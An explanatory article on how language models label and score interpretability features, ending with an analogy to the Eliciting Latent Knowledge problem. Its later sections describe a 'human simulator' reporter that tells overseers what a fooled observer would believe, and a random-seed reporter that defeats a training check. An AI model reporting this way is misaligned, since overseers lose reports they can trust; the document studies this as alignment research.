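# Lossy but faithful feature labels and labels that simulate human expectations

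## Features, labels and the models that write them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody knows in advance what any one of them is for. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and since 2023 they have used other language models for much of the initial work. One model receives examples of what activates a small part of the network under study and writes a short description of that part. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical results. Researchers call these descriptions labels, explanations or interpretations. A label may be wrong in its details because a dozen words cannot describe everything the part does. It may also be wrong because the model that wrote it gave the description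 a reader would expect, and the two kinds of mistake can look alike in the label itself.

### Activations, neurons and features

The network splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long. This list is called the activation, and the later layers use only these activations as input.

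The neuron is the smallest unit that anyone labels. It is one of the intermediate numbers in a feed-forward network, a part of every layer that processes one token at a time. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as active on a token when its value is positive. GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, has 307,200 neurons, and many are hard to describe. A single neuron often activates on inputs that have nothing obvious in common, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons, and these combinations overlap.

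A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network with a single hidden layer, which researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds $x$ from the few that remain:

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and $f_i$ is the strength of that direction at this token. The dictionary holds several times more directions than $x$ has entries, but a typical token uses only a few dozen. Researchers hope that using so few directions at once will make each one stand for one thing. Each direction is called a feature, and $f_i$ is that feature's activation. A neuron is also called a feature when someone treats it as one unit of meaning.

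A feature's function consists of which inputs activate it and how its activation changes what the network computes and writes afterwards. Knowing one of these does not always reveal the other. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and OpenAI's announcement of the same title gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could add one to a running count of sentences, but a label based only on its inputs would be the same in both cases. Conversely, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found a feature that makes the network write words to do with reputation, although the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern.

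People labelled features by hand for a long time, but there are now too many for this to be practical. For Gemma 2 9B, Google's nine-billion-parameter model, Paulo and colleagues used dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a single layer. The model has 42 layers, so one such dictionary per layer would give roughly five and a half million features. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) accompanies autoencoders for every layer and sublayer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the work of Paulo and colleagues, compared labels for 350 features written by models with labels for 35 features written by one human volunteer. The same post put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier automated methods.

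### From passages to a label

Bills and colleagues set the pattern for later work. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in their lecture notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Bills's team ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 passages of text and kept, for each neuron, the 20 passages that activated it most strongly. GPT-4, acting as the explainer, received those passages with the neuron's activation beside each token and wrote a short phrase summarizing what they shared. In a second role, GPT-4 saw only the phrase and another passage, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the label scored. Researchers call the model in this second role a simulator or a scorer, and "judge" covers both terms.

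Paulo and colleagues rebuilt the procedure for SAE features and released the code. Their pipeline runs the network over ten million tokens of web text and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the activating tokens with delimiters, and lists those tokens with their activation strengths after each passage. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, gets all this in one prompt together with a few solved examples. In one example, three passages have the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked, and the answer is a label about common idioms that convey positive sentiment.

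Under the rest of the prompt, the explainer must write a short description, must not list alternative interpretations, and may skip examples it finds uninformative. Even an explainer that followed these instructions perfectly would leave out some detail, so something missing from a label may be due to the prompt.

The choice of passages also shapes the label. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the strongest passages with labels written from a sample of the feature's whole range. The strongest passages gave clear labels that fitted weaker activations badly. The wider sample usually did better, although the explainer sometimes found no pattern in it. For a feature that activates on talk of food and leftovers, the explainer named that topic when given the strongest passages, and a judge using the label was right 89 per cent of the time. When given the random sample, the explainer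 wrote a vague sentence about tokens near prepositions and articles, and the judge's accuracy fell to 54 per cent, close to chance.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the explain-then-score procedure still underlies most evaluations of how interpretable SAE features are. Paulo and colleagues' code is called delphi, and Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features and their labels, runs a version of delphi's predecessor, according to Chen (2026) in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Some newer explainers revise their labels over several rounds. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use an agent that proposes several competing labels for a feature, tests them on prompts written for the purpose, and revises them. They report that this produces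 better labels than the one-shot method.

### Scoring the match

The score that Bills and colleagues introduced is the simulation score. The judge predicts an activation $\hat a_t$ for every token $t$ in a set of passages, and the score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the real activations $a_t$, taken over all the tokens at once:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

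The bars stand for averages. A value of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the feature, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. Doubling every prediction does not change $r$, so the judge has to predict the pattern of activation but not its scale. Because most features are inactive on most text, researchers usually compute the score on a mix of passages that strongly activate the feature and passages chosen at random.

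OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the first labels scored badly by this measure. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had labels that scored 0.8 or more. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still computes a simulation score for each feature that its detector might use.

Detection is a simpler task for the judge, which is given the label and a whole passage and predicts whether the passage activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues argue that this suits SAE features because most are active on less than a thousandth of the text, so knowing when a feature is active matters more than knowing how strongly. They typically test a label on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that do not, presented five at a time in shuffled order.

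The judge's prompt contains a solved example with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", five passages and the correct answers. A judge might take the label to cover any football position, or only the tight end.

| What the passage mentions | Feature active | Judge reads the label broadly | Judge reads it narrowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tight end for the Patriots | yes | yes | yes |
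| Names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | no | no | no |
| A defensive end at a media day | no | yes | no |
| Videos that may not carry advertising | no | no | no |
| A tackle and a guard on the left of the line | yes | yes | no |

Both judges get four passages out of five right. The usual summary, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of activating passages that the judge accepts and the share of other passages that it rejects.

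$$\text{broad: } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac22+\tfrac23\right)\approx 0.83 \qquad\qquad \text{narrow: } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac33\right)=0.75$$

A judge that always output yes, or always output no, would get 0.5. The broad reading causes a false alarm, and the narrow one causes a miss. EleutherAI illustrates both errors with a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "stop" is too broad because it includes every other use of the word, while one that mentions "stop" after "don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

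Simulation and detection measure slightly different things. A label can pick out the right passages but leave the judge unsure which token in them matters, which lowers its simulation score but not its detection score. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.44 between the two scores. Detection has also been cheaper. They estimated that judging 100,000 features with a Llama model would cost $588 by detection, $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation, and $18,700 by the form that predicts one token at a time.

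Both scores also cover only the inputs that activate a feature, not its effect on the network's output. Bills and colleagues tried to account for that effect with what they called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the judge's predictions and measured how much the network's output changed. If the label is good, the output should change little. The test took a lot of compute, so they used correlation as a reasonable substitute. Studies by Chen and by van der Ben and colleagues both found that a label's score also depends on how researchers choose and cut the passages.

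### A label that leaves something out

Paulo and colleagues had an explainer label one SAE feature twice. It wrote the first label from the passages that activated the feature most strongly. That label described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, and mentioned physical barriers, chemical reactions and data processing. The explainer wrote the second label from passages across the feature's whole activation range. That label described separation in space or time, with buffers, zones and cushions as examples, and added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", from the television show. The judge's detection accuracy was 0.74 with the first label and 0.93 with the second.

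The first label misses part of what the feature does, and the need for brevity doesn't explain the omission, because the first label is 32 words long and the second is 29. The explainer had room to mention Buffy but used the space for chemistry and data processing.

The passages given to the explainer may have covered those subjects. In that case the label fairly describes the feature's strongest activations, and the error comes from the choice of passages. Or the passages may have shown little more than the word "buffer" in assorted sentences, and the explainer filled in the rest from general knowledge of the word, as any educated person could have done without seeing the feature. Alignment researchers use the term "human simulator" for a reporter that answers in this second way, as a human observer would. The detection score would be 0.74 in either case, because the judge is given the label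 but has no access to how the explainer arrived at it.

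## Lossy but faithful labels

People use a label to make predictions. Someone who reads "the word 'stop'" can mark where in a new passage the feature should be active, and a judge model does the same when it scores the label. A lossy but faithful label leads to some wrong predictions because it leaves things out, but its content comes from what the feature does, so the explainer would have written a different label if the feature had behaved differently.

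### The least error at a given length

Let $x$ be a situation in which someone could test the feature, usually a passage of text, and let $f(x)$ be what the feature does there. A reader who has the label $\ell$ predicts $J(\ell,x)$. Suppose also that $d$ measures how far a prediction lies from the truth. The label's error is the average of $d$ over all the situations, and the compression loss at $k$ words is the smallest error that any label of at most $k$ words can reach:

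$$D(\ell)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[d(f(x),\,J(\ell,x))\big] \qquad\qquad D^*(k)=\min_{|\ell|\le k} D(\ell)$$

Allowing more words can never raise $D^*(k)$, since every shorter label is still available. If a $k$-word label's error is above $D^*(k)$, the label has some fault besides being short. The judge was right 93 per cent of the time with the 29-word buffer label, so by that measure $D^*(29)$ is at most 0.07 for the feature. $D^*(32)$ can be no higher, so brevity cannot account for the 32-word label's error of 0.26.

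This framing comes from rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for signals that must be sent in fewer bits than an exact copy needs. The rate is the amount of information sent, and the distortion is the expected error in what is received. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the usual form of the problem, which is to minimize the information sent while keeping the expected error within a set limit. $D^*(k)$ is instead the least error possible at a fixed length.

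The number of words in a label only roughly measures how much information it contains, and it depends on the language used. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write labels in a small formal notation, with separate symbols for an exact string, any form of a word, and any word with a given kind of meaning. These labels were about as accurate as English ones but shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, against 139 and 55 for two standard ways of producing English labels. One English label used 17 words to describe the digits "54" as a sign of a year, a time or some other number, while the notation needed only the digits and the symbol for an exact string. Features in later layers needed more parts in the notation, so a fixed word limit probably reduces accuracy more for those features.

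The content of a short label with low error may still be unsound. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats the sparse autoencoder itself as a compressor and cites a known result that a compressed image can use few bits and have a small measured error but still look wrong.

### Too broad, too narrow, or missing a trigger

In EleutherAI's example of "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label that is too broad leaves out a condition, and the one that is too narrow leaves out a trigger. A label can also be too narrow because the explainer added a condition, as in "'stop' after 'don't' in a command". A word limit could explain the two omissions but not the addition, which makes the label longer and less accurate. The explainer more likely added the condition because the passages it was shown happened to be commands.

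How much each omission lowers a label's accuracy depends on the test passages. In an invented example, a collection of text has 1,000 passages containing "stop", where the word follows "don't" in 80, "won't" in 20 and neither in 900. The second-to-last column gives balanced accuracy when the inactive passages are random text, in which "stop" is rare. The last column gives it when the inactive passages are the 900 other uses of "stop".

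| Label | Activating passages accepted | Accuracy, random text | Accuracy, other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the word "stop" | 100 of 100 | about 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 80 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "stop" after "won't" | 20 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The broad label loses almost nothing when tested against random text, but it is no better than guessing when tested against other uses of "stop". The label that mentions only "don't" does worse than the broad label on random text. EleutherAI warns of the same problem with its own scores, because random passages are a weak test of whether a label is too broad.

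Parkhamchuk and Payne found a case of missing triggers in Gemma 2 2B. For one feature, delphi produced the label "The phrase 'so far'". Human experts who tested the feature by hand found that it also activates on "thus far" and "to date", and included all three phrases in their label. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right 97.5 per cent of the time with delphi's label and 59 per cent with the experts'. If the experts were right about the feature, a careful reader should do at least as well with their label, which also covers "so far". Parkhamchuk and Payne think the extra qualifications confused the judge. The error $D(\ell)$ therefore includes the reader's mistakes, and the best label for one reader may not be the best for another.

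### What counts as an error

How lossy a label is depends on the chosen measure $d$. Even measures based only on activations favour different labels. Researchers can ask a model to write new examples from the label and check whether they activate the feature. Boggust and colleagues point out that a slightly narrow label does well on this test because all the examples fall inside the feature's range. If a judge sorts existing passages instead, a slightly broad label does well because it covers every passage that activates the feature.

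The best label for a feature can depend on whether labels are scored on the feature's activations or on its effect on the network's output. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a family of small open models, that activates on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation with no clear pattern but has a much clearer effect on output, making words such as "she", "her" and "herself" more likely to come next. A short label about function words would score best on activations, while "promotes feminine pronouns" would score best on output.

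*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests descriptions separately on inputs and outputs. In the input test, a model reads the description and writes some texts that should activate the feature and some neutral ones. The description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers force the feature's activation to a high value while the network writes, then check whether the description fits that text better than text written with another feature turned up. Most scoring includes only the input test, which puts labels that describe a feature's outputs at a disadvantage. For example, Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts described one feature as anticipating a word related to applications. The judge's detection accuracy was 55 per cent with this label and 85.5 per cent with delphi's description of the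 feature's inputs.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured how errors in feature labels affect the whole network. They approximated one feed-forward network in Pythia 160M with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the feed-forward network's output from its input. The transcoder has 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. For each feature, Llama 3 8B read a one-sentence label and a passage, then estimated the feature's activation on the last token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled these estimates to match the usual spread of real activations and put them back into the network. The network's next-word predictions were then about as bad as when they set the transcoder's output to zero.

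The reason is that Llama correctly rejected only about 80 per cent of the inactive features. Even at 99 per cent, an excellent score in a detection test, it would have marked more than 320 inactive features as active on each token, about ten times the true number of active ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the labels lack detail. A stronger judge might have inferred more from the same labels, so the experiment does not measure how much information is lost when a feature is compressed into one sentence.

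A judge can also grade a label as a whole. In a filtering step of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a model reads a feature's activating passages and rates its reference label from 1 to 5. A 5 means the label is precise and nearly complete, a 4 means it is slightly too broad, and a 3 means it is useful but moderately broad.

Labels can also be judged by how well people can use them. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts a label and asked for three phrases that would activate the feature and one near miss that would not. The experts did at least as well with the formal notation as with English on 9 of 12 features.

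One exception is a feature that activates on days of the week inside full sentences. The notation gave only the days, so many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature weakly. The English label added that the days indicated specific events, and participants wrote longer phrases that activated it more strongly. Another exception is a feature that activates on "expected to", where the extra English made the label worse. It said that the phrase often signals anticipation, and one participant wrongly assumed that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not count.

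### True but weaker labels

A faithful label need not be accurate in every sense. Suppose a feature activates on every "stop" that follows "don't", on some but not all other uses of "stop", and on nothing else. The label "the word 'stop'" correctly excludes all other text, but it includes uses of "stop" on which the feature doesn't activate. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" covers only text on which the feature activates, but it leaves out some of that text. Detection scoring penalizes both labels because it tests whether the feature activates on all the text a label describes and on no other text.

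One claim entails another when the second must be true if the first is. If a feature activates only on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", it activates only on "stop", and therefore only on text. All three claims are true, but the second is weaker than the first, and the third is weaker still.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, uses entailment to order true descriptions of whole activations, and the idea carries over to feature labels. The true descriptions always include empty ones such as "the model is processing text". A test that rewards nothing but truth is therefore easy to pass without describing anything. Denamganaï adds a measure of informativeness:

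$$I(\ell)=-\log_2 \mu(\ell)$$

Here $\mu(\ell)$ is the share of cases that the label is true of. Suppose the cases are the 16,384 features in a dictionary. A label that is true of all of them has an informativeness of 0 bits, a label true of half has 1 bit, and a label true of only 16 has 10 bits. The maximum is 14 bits, for a label true of a single feature. The bits of independent claims add up.

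A false label can be as specific as a true one, so the measure is useful only for ranking labels that are already true. Denamganaï describes the explainer's goal as finding the most informative description that is still true. Informativeness also depends on the other features in the dictionary, whereas $D(\ell)$ concerns one feature at a time, so a label can predict its own feature perfectly and still fit many others.

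### One label for 101 features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happens in labels written by people, which Marks and colleagues had published with their work on tracing circuits of features. The labels cover 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M and average about three words each. Only 235 of the labels are distinct. The most common, "plural nouns", applies to 101 features across 18 layers and four kinds of component. McCann calls this sharing of one label by many features descriptive collision.

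Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.50$ bits. If $n_a$ features share the label $a$, a reader who knows the label still has to choose among them, which takes another $\log_2 n_a$ bits. Averaging over all the features gives the information lost:

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{722}\log_2 n_a \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

The labels keep the other 6.65 bits, or 70 per cent. For "plural nouns" alone the sum is

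$$\frac{101}{722}\times\log_2 101 \approx 0.140\times 6.66\approx 0.93 \text{ bits}$$

so one label accounts for about a third of the whole loss. These figures need a little caution. McCann gives the sources as 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features with one duplicate, which comes to 746.

Some of the loss is certainly omission, because the annotators knew more about some features than they put in the labels. They wrote optional notes for 70 features, and in 39 of these notes they hedged with words such as "mostly" or "except". The notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages, and the prediction of "are" or "were".

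But all 101 labels may be true, and much of the information they lose may be about where the features are located. A reader who knew which of the 18 layers each feature was in could recover up to $\log_2 18\approx 4.2$ of the 6.66 bits lost by "plural nouns" without learning anything more about what the features do. Boggust and colleagues count shared labels as an advantage because they help researchers find duplicates. For two features in different layers of Gemma 2 2B that both activate on "Advertisement", the notation gave identical labels, while the English labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers".

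McCann accepts that some collisions are harmless, but one of the proposed corrections penalizes those too. It divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, so "plural nouns" would lose 99 per cent of its score even if it described all 101 features correctly. The other proposal is better suited to the problem. The judge gets the label and two passages, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and has to give the first a higher probability. A label equally true of both features would score about 0.5. McCann does not run this test, but estimates that with eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, it would take about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score.

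McCann also expects language models to produce more collisions than people do, but has not measured this. Counting identical labels might miss some collisions, because two machine-written labels can mean the same thing in different words. When Boggust and colleagues used a standard method for labeling features in English and ran it repeatedly on the same features with different samples of passages, it never produced the same wording twice for a feature.

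### Searching for the best label

Every tested label puts an upper limit on $D^*(k)$, because the best label cannot be worse than one already found. Finding $D^*(k)$ exactly also requires showing that no other label of the same length does better. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $3\times10^{23}$ five-word strings.

For image networks, researchers have narrowed the search for labels by building them from a fixed list of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) looks for the formula that overlaps most with the image regions where a neuron activates. Trying every formula would take too long, so the method uses beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those.

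In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) present an algorithm that can prove which formula is best. It calculates how good each unfinished formula could become and discards those that cannot be the best. On their most complex set of images, beam search had returned a suboptimal formula for 9 per cent of the neurons in one network, 23 per cent in another and 39 per cent in a third.

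The improvement was small. For the neurons in the first network where the two methods disagreed, the average overlap rose from 0.073 to 0.077 (1 would be a perfect match). La Rosa and Gilpin note that formulas of unlimited length could reach 1. They used formulas of the usual length, about three concepts, so most of the remaining error seems to come from compression.

Their results also include formulas that have equal error but different meanings. Beam search described one neuron as responding to a ball pit or a flower, except in a dining room. The optimal algorithm applied the dining-room exception only to flowers. The two formulas fit equally well because no image showed a ball pit in a dining room. A reader of the first formula would conclude that the neuron doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but the images give no evidence for that. A label can therefore reach the lowest possible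 error and still contain an unsupported claim.

This search does not extend easily to English. It needs images in which someone has already marked every concept, and the number of formulas grows exponentially with formula length. La Rosa and Gilpin expect language data to be even harder, because nearly every word falls under several concepts.

Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, tried to search ordinary vocabulary directly. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, improves a set of numbers by many small steps, but words do not change by small steps. Schulz and Fallows therefore represented a one-token label as a list of probabilities $p$, one for every token in the vocabulary, and gave Llama 3 8B a blend of all the tokens in those proportions. They asked it whether each word in a text was an example of the blended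 concept, and adjusted $p$ to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{acc}}+\lambda_{\text{ent}}L_{\text{ent}}+\lambda_{\text{kl}}L_{\text{kl}}$$

The first term is the error in predicting the feature's activations. The second pushes the blend towards a single token, and the third favours tokens to which Llama assigns high probability at that point in the prompt. The two $\lambda$s weight the second and third terms.

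The method was applied to four artificial features that were either on or off. For a feature that activated on animals, it settled on the label "animal" after about 500 steps. For a mammal feature, it also settled on "animal" at first, because the training data contained few non-mammals and the broad label was rarely wrong. When the data included more non-mammals, it found "mamm", the start of "mammal". It failed on palindromes, ending at the token "a", because Llama could not recognize them reliably even with the correct label.

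Schulz and Fallows never extended the method to multi-token labels, and it needed a separate run for every feature, which took a lot of compute. They later dropped it because it had not performed as well as they hoped. Even if it had, the feature's activations alone would not have determined the label, because the third term rewards tokens to which Llama assigns high probability, regardless of when the feature activates.

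## Labels fitted to what an observer expects

The term "human simulator" comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that it represents internally but its users cannot check. Their questions are about the outside world, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, so the idea needs some adjustment to apply to feature labels.

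### The guarded diamond

An AI system runs the machinery of the vault. Its core is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage the camera would show afterwards. People rate examples of predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would rate highly. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, though, the predictor has to model what happened to the camera, so the information should be somewhere in its activations.

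Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language. They train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can be sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training.

The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and picks the description that fits. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

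In the easy cases that person would be right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and people cannot supply reliable training answers for those cases. If people make mistakes in the easy cases too, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes.

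Favouring the simpler reporter doesn't reliably help. A larger predictor may need a more complicated translation, while the human simulator only has to model a person, which gets no harder as the predictor grows.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove formal versions of two of these claims. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every reporter that performs as well as possible in all situations is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training can still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the method doesn't favor some reporters over others that perform equally well. The theorem for this second case doesn't give a probability.

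### Answers that vary without reporting anything

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* sorts most of them by the counterexample that defeats them. One group of proposals uses the fact that the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while the direct translator's answer depends on what really happened. Training could then reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

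The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The reporter works out which stories a person would find possible after seeing the footage and how likely each would seem, then uses the seed to pick one.

In the invented example below, four internal states lead to identical footage. A person who watched it would think no theft slightly more likely than theft.

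| Internal state | The diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator | Random-seed reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | stolen |
| 3 | stolen | stolen | safe | safe |
| 4 | stolen | stolen | safe | stolen |

The random-seed reporter's answers vary as much as the direct translator's, so a reward for variation cannot separate them. The difference lies in the mutual information $I(A;Y)$, the number of bits that an answer $A$ gives about what happened, $Y$. If the four states are equally likely,

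$$I(A;Y)=1 \text{ (direct translator)},\qquad 0 \text{ (human simulator)},\qquad 0 \text{ (random-seed reporter)}$$

The random-seed reporter also does well in training. People are sure what happened in those cases, which leaves it only one story to pick.

Other proposals met similar objections. One was to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that the model extrapolates to the truth. ARC replied that a model told which evaluator it faces could learn to imitate each one, and would behave badly when asked to satisfy an evaluator that never appeared in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach, varying the quality of oversight during training and then asking the model to meet an ideal evaluator's standard when it is used. Another group of proposals rewards answers that help a second AI guess the predictor's activations, much as some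 newer systems for describing activations do.

### The definition for labels

A label is expectation-fitted if it would stay the same when the feature's function changed but the observer's expectation did not. The observer reads the passages given to the explainer but cannot see where the feature is active in them. If the observer could see the activations too, the definition would cover every label from a prompted explainer, because such an explainer is given only the passages with activations marked, and a change that left these the same would not affect its label.

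Suppose an explainer receives ten recipes in which a feature activates on the word "until", and writes "cooking instructions". Someone who saw the recipes but not the activations would also expect a feature about cooking. If the explainer would have written the same label had the feature activated on the numbers in those recipes, the label is expectation-fitted. If it would have written "numbers in recipes" instead, the label depends at least partly on what the feature does.

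In symbols, let $G(f,e)$ be the label that the explainer writes for a feature with function $f$ when the observer's expectation is $e$. The label is expectation-fitted if

$$G(f,e)=G(f',e)$$

for every other function $f'$ that leaves $e$ the same. Because explainers vary their wording from run to run, "the same label" has to mean labels with the same content.

A lossy but faithful label also stays the same under some changes to the feature. The label "the word 'until'" would not change if the feature stopped activating on "until" before a time of day, because a label that short can't include the exception. The functions $f$ and $f'$ must therefore differ enough that the best labels of that length would differ too.

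The random-seed reporter exposes a gap on the other side. An explainer could pick among several respectable topics according to small, irrelevant details of the activations. Its labels would change with the feature, so they would not be expectation-fitted, but they would be no more faithful for that. A faithful explainer's label should also fit its own feature better than a label written for a different one. With $D_f(\ell)$ for the error of label $\ell$ on a feature with function $f$, this means that on average

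$$D_f\big(G(f,e)\big) < D_f\big(G(f',e)\big)$$

A random-seed explainer fails this condition because its labels would fit just as well if someone shuffled them among the features.

An explainer can fit a label to what an observer expects without intending to deceive, and the label can still be true. If the feature is active throughout the recipes, "cooking instructions" is correct, although the explainer would have written it whether or not it was.

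### Three routes to the expected label

Unrepresentative examples can lead an explainer to the label a reader would expect. Van der Ben and colleagues gave their explainers only the ten passages that activated a feature most strongly. If a feature is active wherever "until" appears but most strongly in recipes, a label that mentions cooking is a reasonable summary of those passages.

Even with good examples, an explainer may also fill gaps from its prior, meaning what it would have predicted before seeing them. Some of this is unavoidable, since any useful label covers passages the explainer has not seen, but the prompt can encourage more of it. Van der Ben and colleagues ask in their prompt what "concept or pattern" the feature detects and don't allow for a feature without one, so an explainer that has found nothing is still instructed to name something. The 32-word buffer label, which mentions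 chemical reactions and data processing, may have arisen this way.

Explainers that read activations directly can also fill gaps. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. These are the closest existing counterpart to ARC's reporter. *Building better activation oracles* points out that such a model may infer the surrounding text and answer from that, which a model with access only to the text could also do.

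The remaining route is training or selection for labels that people or judges find convincing. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned several explainers on labels from Neuronpedia, which language models had written. The explainer receives the feature's direction $v$ in place of a word in its prompt, and training raises the probability that it writes the reference label $\ell^*_v$:

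$$L=-\mathbb{E}_v\big[\log p(\ell^*_v\mid v)\big]$$

The loss measures agreement with the reference label, whether or not that label is right. For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, which activates on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", Neuronpedia's label described technical terms about computation and algorithms. The original explainer may have been given mostly passages about computing, or may have summarized their topic without accounting for the marked words. The trained explainer produced "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", which Li and colleagues consider correct.

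A judge scored this better label 0. The judge had to assess whether the label accurately described when the feature activates, but its prompt supplied only the new label and Neuronpedia's. Anyone choosing between explainers by that score would have favoured the one that repeated the mistake.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead scores a model's explanation of itself by how well a judge can use it to predict the model's behaviour. This ties the reward to what the model does, but the judge may predict much of that behaviour without relying on the explanation. In tests on explanations of classifiers, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found results consistent with judges mostly solving the classification task directly, with the explanation making only a small difference.

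Replacing the class names with neutral codes was supposed to stop this, but explanations then scored higher if they revealed which code stood for which class. A baseline that used the class names as its "concepts" outscored the other concept-based methods, even though it contained no information about the classifier. Judges of feature labels can use this shortcut less because they cannot tell which feature to predict without a label. They can still fill in a vague label with their own idea of what such a feature would do.

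### How far the analogy holds

ARC's human simulator is a failure because the reporter can use activations that contain a better answer. A prompted explainer lacks this access because it receives only passages and the activations recorded on them. If those passages don't show that the buffer feature also activates on "Buffy", the explainer has no evidence of this.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the one the reporter considers most probable. An explainer that makes its best guess from poor examples gives an honest but wrong answer. The error comes from ignorance, so the analogy with the human simulator fails. The label isn't fitted to expectations either, because the explainer would have written a different one if the activations in its examples had been different.

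An explainer can also fill gaps honestly, by picking the most likely label when the examples fit several. It resembles the human simulator much more closely when the examples contain evidence against the expected label and it writes that label anyway. The recipe label fits this description, since the prompt included the marks on "until".

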